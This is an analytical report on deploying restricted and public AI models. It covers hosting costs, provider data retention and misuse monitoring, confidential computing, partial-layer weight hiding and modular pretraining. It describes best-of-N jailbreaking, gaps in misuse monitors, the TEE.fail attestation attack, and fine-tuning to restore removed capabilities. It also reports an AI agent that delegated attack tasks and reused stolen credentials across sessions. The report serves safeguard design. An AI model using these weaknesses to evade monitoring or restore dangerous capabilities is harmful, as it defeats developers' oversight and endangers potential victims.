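The market research company IDC put on-premises equipment at 15.9% of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026). This suggests that a substantial minority of organisations run AI on their own machines, but the figure measures spending rather than the number of organisations, and it covers all kinds of AI. A few very large cloud companies buy so much equipment that the on-premises share could be low even if thousands of hospitals had their own servers.

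Smaller institutions are probably less able to run models on their own machines. *HARISSA* cites research showing that rural and independent American hospitals adopt AI at lower rates, and names infrastructure, staff and funding as the barriers. Similarly, the paper on self-prompting models says that dental schools may be unable to afford the hardware that large models need.

### What owned hardware costs

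An organisation that buys a server pays nearly the same amount whether it uses the machine constantly or hardly at all. The cost per request therefore depends mainly on the number of requests. A worked example shows how much. It assumes that:

- a server with eight graphics processors costs $300,000 and lasts three years, or $100,000 a year;
- it draws 6 kilowatts around the clock at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, or about $6,000 a year;
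- maintenance and part of an engineer's time cost $70,000 a year;
- each request contains 1,000 tokens of input and produces 500 tokens of output;
- people use the service 12 hours a day, every day, and the server can keep up.

The total is about $176,000 a year. The busy case below uses 15 requests a second, the load that *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* gives for a mid-sized hospital. The quiet case uses 40 requests an hour, the load on the server in the busiest hour of the Bonn pilot.

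| | Busy server | Quiet server |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 54,000 | 40 |
| Requests per year | 237 million | 175,000 |
| Tokens per year | 355 billion | 263 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.50 | $670 |

The same mix of tokens would cost about $23 per million at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The busy hospital would pay far less with its own server, but the quiet one would spend $176,000 a year on work for which Anthropic would charge about $6,100.

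The two options cost the same at about 13,800 requests a day, or 2% of the busy load. In Bonn's busiest hour, the 22 radiologists made fewer than two requests each. A hospital would need about 630 people making requests at that rate for 12 hours a day to break even.

Comparing the server with Fable makes the server look better than it should, because a model that fits on it would be less capable. Weng and colleagues paid $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.3 Chat. At those prices, this mix costs about $5.80 per million tokens, and the break-even point rises to about 55,000 requests a day. The model cost about $0.018 per report on their task, so a hospital could label a million reports for about $18,000.

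Organisations with narrow tasks can buy much less hardware. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that their model could be fine-tuned and run on a single consumer graphics card, and the Heidelberg team used one workstation. But published costs for local models are often based on heavy use. The Emory calculation spreads the price of the card over 4,000 hours a year at 4,500 reports an hour, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital with 180,000 reports to process would pay 100 times as much for hardware per report, unless it also used the card for other work.

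An organisation that makes few requests usually pays extra to host its own model in exchange for privacy or control. Larger organisations may save money as well, because a server can process many people's requests together.

### Who looks after a local model

Critics of self-hosting argue that it makes an organisation responsible for security when the provider may be better at it. Hospitals are frequent targets of ransomware, and a large cloud company can afford far more security staff. Nowak and colleagues accept that local hosting does not by itself make data safe. The software around the model may contain flaws or malicious code, an administrator may set it up wrongly, and stored chats are another set of sensitive records to protect.

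The Bonn team responded by assuming that an attacker might already be inside. They put the model on an internal network with no route to the outside, used a firewall to block all but a few approved connections, and wrote automated tests that try to reach the internet and check that the attempts fail. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the system shuts down the affected software. The system passed its tests, and the monitoring detected no breach during the pilot, though the pilot was short, lasting one week with 22 users. The team has published the software so that other hospitals don't have to design their own.

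Running a model locally also concentrates legal responsibility on the organisation. A hospital that runs its own model needs no business associate agreement with a model provider, but HIPAA still requires it to analyse the risks and protect the records. A provider would have been directly liable for its own failures, but the hospital no longer has one.

The difficulty of updating local copies matters less for a fixed clinical task, where a hospital may want the model to stay the same, than it does for safeguards. After Anthropic received the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier in under three weeks and applied it to every user at once. If a similar problem were found in an open-weight model, each organisation running a copy would have to learn of it and fix it separately.

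Self-hosting organisations are also poorly placed to detect misuse. A provider can compare requests from many customers and notice an attack spread over several accounts, while a hospital sees only its own traffic. Bonn's agreement with its works council restricts even that view, because it forbids the hospital to collect usage statistics to monitor its staff. The danger is small for a model that translates radiology reports. But a hospital that installed a model like Mythos to test its own network would have to watch for employees who misused it. It would also have to guard the weights as carefully as its patients' records, because a thief who copied them could use the model indefinitely without any safeguards.

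## Can the restricted version reach organisations that cannot share their data?

A provider can watch for misuse of a hosted model by keeping records of what customers do with it. A customer can keep those records to itself by hosting its own model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a compromise in which the customer stores the records and the provider's automated systems read them. Another approach is to install the closed model on the customer's site and rely on special hardware to prevent copying.

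### Why detecting misuse requires records

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly altered versions of the same request until one gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described a slower pattern in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and either conversation could be ordinary research.

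The attacker may also be using an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that thieves have taken business customers' login credentials, and that such thefts are hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

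Under an ordinary zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, but it can't review an earlier conversation when a later one looks suspicious.

Some customers find it hard to let an AI provider store their data. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold non-public information, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may see. A business that adds a provider that stores sensitive data may also have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts.

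### The 30-day rule

Anthropic initially chose to keep the records. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it finished an internal report on 2 April about how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. The retention rule took effect on 9 June, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched.

The rule applies to models whose capabilities cross certain thresholds, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the three generations of Fable and the three of Mythos, so the public and restricted versions have the same default. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

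Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero retention agreements. They could turn on retention in a single workspace and keep zero retention in the others, so a bank could use Fable for code that contained no client information. Anthropic stores the records of customers who use its own platform, while Amazon and Google store those from Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform in their own clouds.

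By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This limits who sees the data, but it doesn't help an organisation whose rules forbid any outside review.

American hospitals may be less affected than banks. Anthropic's *API and data retention* directs organisations with patient records to a separate HIPAA-ready service. That service relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. Only some configurations of it can use the Covered Models.

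### Microsoft's objection and OpenAI's alternative

The day after the launch, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cited Reuters and The Verge. The radio station 97.9 WEVE reported that Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft was also selling Fable 5 to customers through its Foundry platform, so it evidently objected to the terms for its own data and not to the model.

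In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), where it said it was testing the system with early customers. In one form of the system, the records stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, which OpenAI was still developing, OpenAI stores the records but encrypts them with keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

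In both forms, automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, they send OpenAI its category and severity but none of the text. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

Nobody at OpenAI can read the conversation to see that the alert was false, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to clear itself. The promise of no access has one exception. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero retention, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

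Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over how much raw content a provider needs in addition to misuse signals. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

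Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's position. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 20 August that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own clouds. Anthropic announced the plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The system entered public beta in late November.

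For a customer that turns on all its options, the system works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request, and the model answers it on machines run by Anthropic or a cloud company. The existing safeguards screen each request individually.
2. The system writes a record of the exchange to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company retains a copy after the transfer.
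3. Automated systems read a rolling window of these records. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff retrieve it and investigate.

The customer's key stops people from reading the text, but the detector can still read it. In Anthropic's general arrangement for such keys, described in its *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and gives Anthropic access to it. The cloud company's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The log shows the customer when Anthropic used the key, but not what the software did with the decrypted text.

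On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. This may suit a bank that already trusts Amazon with its records but has no approval to add Anthropic as a supplier. Microsoft Foundry was not yet supported when the beta began.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. They cannot submit new batch jobs, which companies use to process large numbers of requests cheaply, or start sessions in Anthropic's own service for running agents. A customer that manages its own key also cannot require the Covered Models to answer in a fixed data format. A hospital that wanted to extract fields from a million reports would have to do so without batch jobs or a fixed format.

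### Which terms cover Mythos

Since 1 September, Anthropic has also offered some customers ordinary zero retention until they can move to the new system. The offer lists only the Fable models and covers only internal business applications. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential in August. The risk may be small because the customers are large, known organisations that use a version with classifiers, but commercial pressure is an equally plausible reason for the change.

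The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can also cover the restricted version. Anthropic's current documentation lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the models that eligible organisations can use under it. A security team that wants Mythos without letting Anthropic keep its data therefore needs two approvals, one for the restricted version and one for the data arrangement. Before late November, it would have needed special permission from Anthropic.

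| Arrangement | Fable (public) | Mythos (restricted) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention by the provider | Yes | Yes, for approved users | The default |
| Temporary zero retention | Yes, for eligible organisations | Not in the general offer | Available for a limited time |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes, for eligible organisations | Yes, for approved users that are also eligible | Public beta |

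OpenAI's announcement covers its frontier models in general and does not mention GPT-5.6-Cyber, its restricted model at the time, so it is uncertain whether a customer could use Private Safety Processing with that model or its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear how far the rollout has progressed.

### What customers still have to take on trust

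Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A customer cannot tell whether the new systems catch as many attacks as the provider can catch by holding 30 days of records, or how many alerts its own staff will have to investigate.

Separate storage may also weaken detection. The original rule let Anthropic compare activity across accounts. If every customer keeps its own records and an attacker steals logins from three companies, the evidence is split among them. The automated systems could still connect the three by keeping some summary of what they read, but that summary would itself be retained data. Gogia makes the same point about OpenAI's design, saying that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something, and that the hard part is verifying what it retains.

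Anthropic's general terms allow it to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged them, even under a zero retention agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that Anthropic retains no copy under the new system. A customer that needs an absolute guarantee would have to get it in its contract.

Popular AI also objects that the customer's cloud still holds a copy of the prompts. A law firm that previously kept no record of its prompts now has one that an opponent could demand in court or a thief could steal. The new arrangement therefore does little for an organisation that wants no record to exist, though it helps a lot if the organisation's main worry is the provider.

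Finally, whoever reviews an alert now works for the customer. This makes sense when a thief or a rogue employee is misusing the account, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop it. But if the customer's own management is behind the misuse, management can ignore the alert. OpenAI's design handles this case better in principle, since OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can act on them. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, although it can refuse to admit a suspicious organisation. Careful vetting matters more for Mythos than for Fable, because fewer classifiers restrict Mythos users' access to the dangerous capabilities.

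### Confidential computing

Even under these systems, the customer's text passes through the provider's machines in readable form. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) explains that administrators of an ordinary cloud server can inspect its memory and could extract a customer's prompts or the model's weights. A technique called confidential computing can protect this data by using hardware that encrypts the memory while a program is running, so that even an administrator sees only scrambled data.

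The user also needs to know that the right program is running inside. The hardware proves this through remote attestation. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. If the provider changes a single line of the program, the fingerprint changes. The user's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. It sends data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match.

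Apple has used a related design since 2024 for AI requests that an iPhone cannot handle itself. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the phone sends data only after verifying that the server is running a published version. If OpenAI or Anthropic did the same with their misuse detectors, customers would no longer have to rely on a promise about what data the detectors retain, but attackers could study the published detectors too.

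Confidential computing seems to slow a model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. The delay came mainly from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, so it almost disappeared for large models and long texts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) sets out three requirements that designers find hard to meet together: keeping the customer's data private without exposing the model, leaving the model's answers unchanged, and adding little computation. It lists confidential virtual machines with graphics processors as one proposed solution and presents its own system, Talaria, as another.

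The same hardware can protect the developer from the customer. The developer would send the customer an encrypted copy of the weights and keep the key. The customer's server would prove that it was running software the developer had approved in protected memory, and the developer would then release the key to that server alone. The customer could use the model on its own premises without seeing the unencrypted weights.

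Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the approved software for Fable would have to include the classifiers. The developer could use attestation to make the weights decrypt only when the classifiers are present, and could send approved users a different program without the classifiers. In principle, a developer can give two groups of customers different versions of one model to run on their own machines.

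The weak point is that the customer, or anyone who bribes its staff, has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered the secret keys that Intel's and AMD's protected environments use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks.

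The attack matters less in a cloud company's guarded data centre than in a customer's server room. A developer might accept the risk for a model that rivals will match in a few months, but probably not for one as dangerous as Mythos.

### Hiding only part of the model

Sealing the whole model also prevents the customer from adapting it. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang et al., 2025) proposes hiding a few layers in protected hardware and giving the customer the rest in readable form.

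A language model processes text through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The developer puts the first k layers into the protected hardware, which sends its output to the remaining layers on the customer's ordinary processors. The customer can fine-tune these remaining layers on its own data, and neither the data nor the requests leave the building.

A thief who copies the open layers still needs the first k layers. The thief can try to rebuild them by distillation, which means sending the model many inputs, recording its answers, and training substitute layers until the assembled copy gives the same answers.

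Earlier work on small models hid the last layer instead. Huang and colleagues found that this does not protect large language models, because distillation could replace the hidden layer and produce a copy that worked as well as the original. Hiding the same number of layers at the beginning protected the model better, and customers could adapt it about as well.

The position matters because a substitute for an early layer will be slightly wrong, and every later layer works on the result. If each layer enlarged an error by 10%, to take an illustrative figure, an error in the first layer would be about 17 times as large after 30 more layers, while an error in the last layer would not grow. Huang and colleagues argue that a deep model has a transition layer, and that even small errors in the layers before it can make the reconstruction fail.

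Hiding more layers makes theft harder but leaves the customer fewer to adjust. The team developed a measure for choosing how many to hide. It estimates how well each option protects the model without training a stolen copy to test it. The complete method is called SOLID.

They tested it on five models with between 1.3 billion and 70 billion weights, and report a better balance of protection and adaptability than earlier methods. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, tested adaptation on six tasks and the attackers' copies on sixteen benchmarks. It found that the method protected models about as well as the alternatives while hiding less than a tenth as many weights.

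If few weights are hidden, a customer needs only a small amount of protected memory and can run the rest of the model on processors it already owns. Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers of roughly 0.9 billion weights each, and two of those layers would take up about 3.5 gigabytes at the usual precision.

These results show only that certain distillation attacks failed, and a well-funded thief could use far more data than a research team. The method also relies on protected hardware, so anyone who breaks that protection, as *TEE.fail* did, gets the hidden layers directly. Even the largest model tested is much less capable than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict.

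SOLID protects against theft but not misuse. A customer that can fine-tune most of the layers can probably train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot see this happen. The method therefore suits a model with no dangerous capabilities, or a restricted version for a customer that the developer already trusts with them. It does not let a developer give everyone the public version while keeping those capabilities locked. Separate research addresses that problem.

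### Closed models on disconnected networks

Governments already run closed models on networks with no connection to the internet. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had installed GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them, so that secrets would not end up in its weights.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that work in classified environments. These models refuse less often when users give them classified material, so they count as restricted versions.

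Google sells something similar to a wider range of customers. In August 2025 it made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, a set of servers that a customer can install in its own data centre and disconnect from the internet. Google protects the models with confidential computing on both the main and graphics processors. Early customers included two Singaporean government agencies. Since May 2025, the French company Mistral has offered to install its Medium 3 model on customers' machines without publishing the weights.

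These cases show that developers can let customers host a model themselves while keeping its weights closed. Developers that refuse do so by choice, for reasons including the fear of theft, the work of supporting many installations and the loss of oversight. Most of the examples date from 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their current pairs of models, so they do not show that any developer would install Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber in a customer's data centre.

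Unlike a hospital or power company, a government can offer guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, and it can punish theft severely. It is also worth the extra work to a developer, who must carry each update into the building and may need cleared engineers to install it. On a disconnected network, the developer's misuse detector receives no data, so the government agency using the model has to monitor its own users.

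A power company that wants to test a disconnected control network with Mythos could copy software or configuration files to a connected machine and have the model examine them there, if the company's rules allow it. The model still could not test how the live system responds.

### How the options compare

| Option | Who can see the customer's text | What the developer can detect | What the customer can modify | Risk of weight theft |
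|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | Provider's automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | Patterns across requests and accounts | What the service allows | Weights stay with the provider or its cloud partners |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Automated systems and the customer's staff | Patterns in the customer's records, though the customer reviews the alerts | What the service allows | As above |
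| Private Safety Processing | Automated systems and the customer's staff | Category and severity of an alert | What the service allows | Weights stay with the provider or its cloud partners |
| Hosted model in protected hardware | Only the customer, if the protection holds | What the approved software reports | What the service allows | Somewhat lower than ordinary hosting |
| Whole model sealed on the customer's site | Only the customer | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Little, unless the approved software allows it | Higher, as the customer has the hardware |
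| First layers sealed, the rest open (SOLID) | Only the customer | Nothing | Most of the layers | Higher still, as most weights are readable |
| Closed model on a disconnected government network | The agency, and cleared staff if a cloud company runs it | Little or nothing | What the contract allows | Depends on the site's security |
| Open-weight model on the customer's site | Only the customer | Nothing | Everything | None, as the weights are public |

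A bank or law firm may be allowed to send text to a provider but not to let the provider keep it. For such an organisation, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards removes most of the obstacle to using both Fable and Mythos, if the organisation is eligible and can accept a beta product. OpenAI's system would do much the same for the models it covers.

An organisation that is not allowed to send its text outside still has no general way to get Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. Confidential computing might satisfy some of these organisations, because the provider could prove that its staff cannot read the text. The model would stay with the provider, which would be much less risky for the developer than shipping the weights, and the provider could keep using its classifiers and updating the model. This would not help a site with no outside connection, where the practical choice for now is an open-weight model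 a few months behind.

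## What does it cost to produce several versions?

A developer that gives its public and restricted versions different weights must produce two sets. The second set costs either nearly as much as another full training run or only a few per cent of one, depending on the method.

### Filtering and branching

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability profile" for the set of abilities that a version should have. Every profile includes a core of general ability, and some add restricted subjects. The public might get only the core, while a vaccine laboratory might also get virology and a security firm might also get cybersecurity.

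To create a profile by data filtering, a developer trains a model on the core text plus only the subjects that belong in the profile. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it is trained to predict a huge collection of text. Pretraining mixes all subjects into the same weights, and researchers have no reliable way to remove one afterwards. The developer therefore has to train a model from scratch for each profile, so five profiles need five full runs even if 99% of the text is the same.

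Branching avoids most of this repetition. The developer trains one base model on the core text, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on one of the subjects left out of the core text. The developer usually mixes some core text into the fine-tuning data so that the copy doesn't lose general ability.

In one experiment, Roland and colleagues had about 16 billion tokens of core text and 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. The table uses these amounts to compare how much text a developer would have to process for five profiles, one with the core alone and four that each add one subject. For branching, it assumes that each copy is trained once on its subject's text along with four times as much core text, the mix the team used for fully fine-tuned copies.

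| Method | What the developer trains | Tokens processed | Cost relative to one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | A single model on everything | 16.16 billion | 1.00 |
| Filtering | Five models from scratch | 80.16 billion | 4.96 |
| Branching | One base model and four fine-tuned copies | 16.80 billion | 1.04 |

If an ordinary run cost $100 million, five filtered models would cost about $496 million and the branched ones about $104 million. A developer that wanted only two versions, one with none of the four subjects and one with all of them, would pay about $199 million with filtering and $104 million with branching.

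Branching is this cheap only because the four subjects make up 1% of the text. It would cost more if the restricted ability needed a large share of the training. The calculation leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A developer would probably have to repeat at least part of that stage for each model.

### What filtering does to general ability

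Filtering would have much greater drawbacks if it also made the public version worse at everything else. Two groups tested whether it does in 2025 by training models from scratch with and without a filter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used harmless questions about dual-use biology as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of about 6,000 listed terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so filtering did not shorten training.

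| Filter | Dual-use biology (average of two tests) | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then mild in the final stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Mild throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests, so the filters removed most of the knowledge they test. General ability barely changed. The apparent gain from the mild filter comes almost entirely from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. That gain may be chance, since there was only one model per filter.

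*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, science, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisier, improving with some filter settings and worsening with others.

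A stricter filter removes more of the dangerous knowledge but also more harmless text on related subjects. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly reduced ability in chemistry and biology. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets.

Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this side effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They hid individual medical words and phrases during training instead of discarding whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, the models lost less ability in biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth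 of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. The gap grew with model size, and tests of other subjects showed no noticeable loss.

All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions or measures of how well a model predicts text. Such tests might not reveal a weakness that would appear in a long research project. Even so, three teams using different filters found little general damage, so the main drawbacks of a filtered public version are the second training run and weaker performance on closely related subjects.

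### What the filter itself costs

Sorting the text takes far less computation than training on it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most thorough filter, including building the classifier, required 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went to generating examples to train the classifier.

The filter took more machine time than this suggests. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 that one training run took. The share is presumably this high because keyword searches and a small classifier leave most of a processor's power unused. A developer making several profiles could label the text once and use the labels for all of them.

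The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tested ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's larger models, and would have cost too much to apply to the whole collection. They instead used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate. When they added a second step in which Sonnet checked the small model's decisions, the filtered model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one.

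For research models, even several full runs are affordable. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

A developer might also be able to avoid training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about dual-use biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness in a published model, since an attacker can supply the passage. But a company that hosts a filtered model could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggested this but did not build it. It would probably work better for facts that a model can look up than for a skill such as writing exploits.

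### How GRAM makes several profiles in one run

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, propose a way to get several profiles from a single pretraining run. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. After each batch of text, ordinary training adjusts all the model's weights so that it would predict that text slightly better. GRAM limits which weights each kind of text can adjust:

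1. **Add the modules.** Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. The team placed four small blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. In the main test, each was a tenth as wide as the large block.
2. **Train on core text.** The large block is active, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the shared weights. In 20% of these batches, one randomly chosen module is active too, so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.
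3. **Train on restricted text.** For a batch about virology, the large block and the virology module work together. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared weights only half the time. The other three modules are inactive and do not change.
4. **Choose a profile.** When someone uses the model, the provider keeps the modules that belong in that person's profile and switches off the others.

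For an input x, the combined output of these blocks is:

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + m₃ · nuclear(x) + m₄ · Lisp(x)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Increasing m from 0 to 1 gradually raises the model's ability in that subject without affecting the core.

The team first tried the method on two million computer-written children's stories, treating themes such as alien encounters as the restricted subjects. One test story began with a boy who heard a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

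### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of training, so they convert each loss into a "compute ratio". They train an ordinary baseline model on all the text, find the point in its training at which it reached the same loss on that subject, and divide by the full length of its training:

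compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Here L(s) is the baseline's loss on the subject after s training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the step at which the baseline reaches a given loss. The team fits the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to about 100 measurements taken during training.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 12,000, its ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6. Ideally, a model's ratio would be at least 1 on the subjects in its profile and 0 on the rest.

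Because loss falls slowly late in training, a ratio of 0.6 can correspond to a small increase in loss, and it does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its knowledge. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, the model's loss would be only about 5% higher than the baseline's. The difference may still matter, because in the team's example sentences it was mainly in specialist words such as "fission" and "scission", while the model predicted ordinary words about as well as before.

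The story experiment shows the trade-off in the third step of GRAM. When text on restricted themes never adjusted the shared weights, the ratio was 0.69 for switched-off themes and 0.88 for themes left on. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. A developer therefore has to trade cleaner removal against stronger restricted versions.

### The 800-million-weight test

The main test used the 16 billion core tokens listed in the table, which came from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, two kinds of branching, and an unlearning method that tries to remove a subject from a finished model.

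GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models on the core, and on subjects whether they were left on or switched off. The virology ratio was about 0.98 with the virology module on. The team reports a fivefold reduction in computing power, because filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles and GRAM used the computing power of one.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared base model, did about as well. LoRA is the usual kind. The team trained a base model on core text, froze it, and fitted one adapter for each subject. This is a form of branching, and it also used no more computing power than one ordinary run. The virology ratio was about 0.95 with the adapter on. Fully fine-tuned copies performed similarly, but the developer would have to store and run each one as a complete model. The fivefold saving in computing power is therefore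 relative to separate filtered runs, and a developer could get it without GRAM.

The team also tested whether an attacker could restore a model's ability in a missing subject by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored most of the ability after unlearning, while GRAM and the adapters resisted it about as well as filtering did. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject, compared with the roughly 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

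GRAM worked better than adapters when a profile included several subjects. With all four modules on, the model did as well in virology as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four adapters lowered performance in every subject. Switching four modules on or off gives 16 possible profiles, which would otherwise take 16 training runs on filtered data. This advantage matters little to a developer with one public and one restricted version.

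### When the labels are incomplete

Filtering and GRAM both require the developer to know which text belongs to which subject. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text and trained models with 400 million weights.

With filtering and adapters, unlabelled text counted as core text, so the base model learned the restricted subjects from it. With GRAM, unlabelled text adjusted the whole model, including every module. When the restricted subjects were switched off or left out, their average ratio was 0.85 with both filtering and adapters, and 0.60 with GRAM. GRAM's core ability was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

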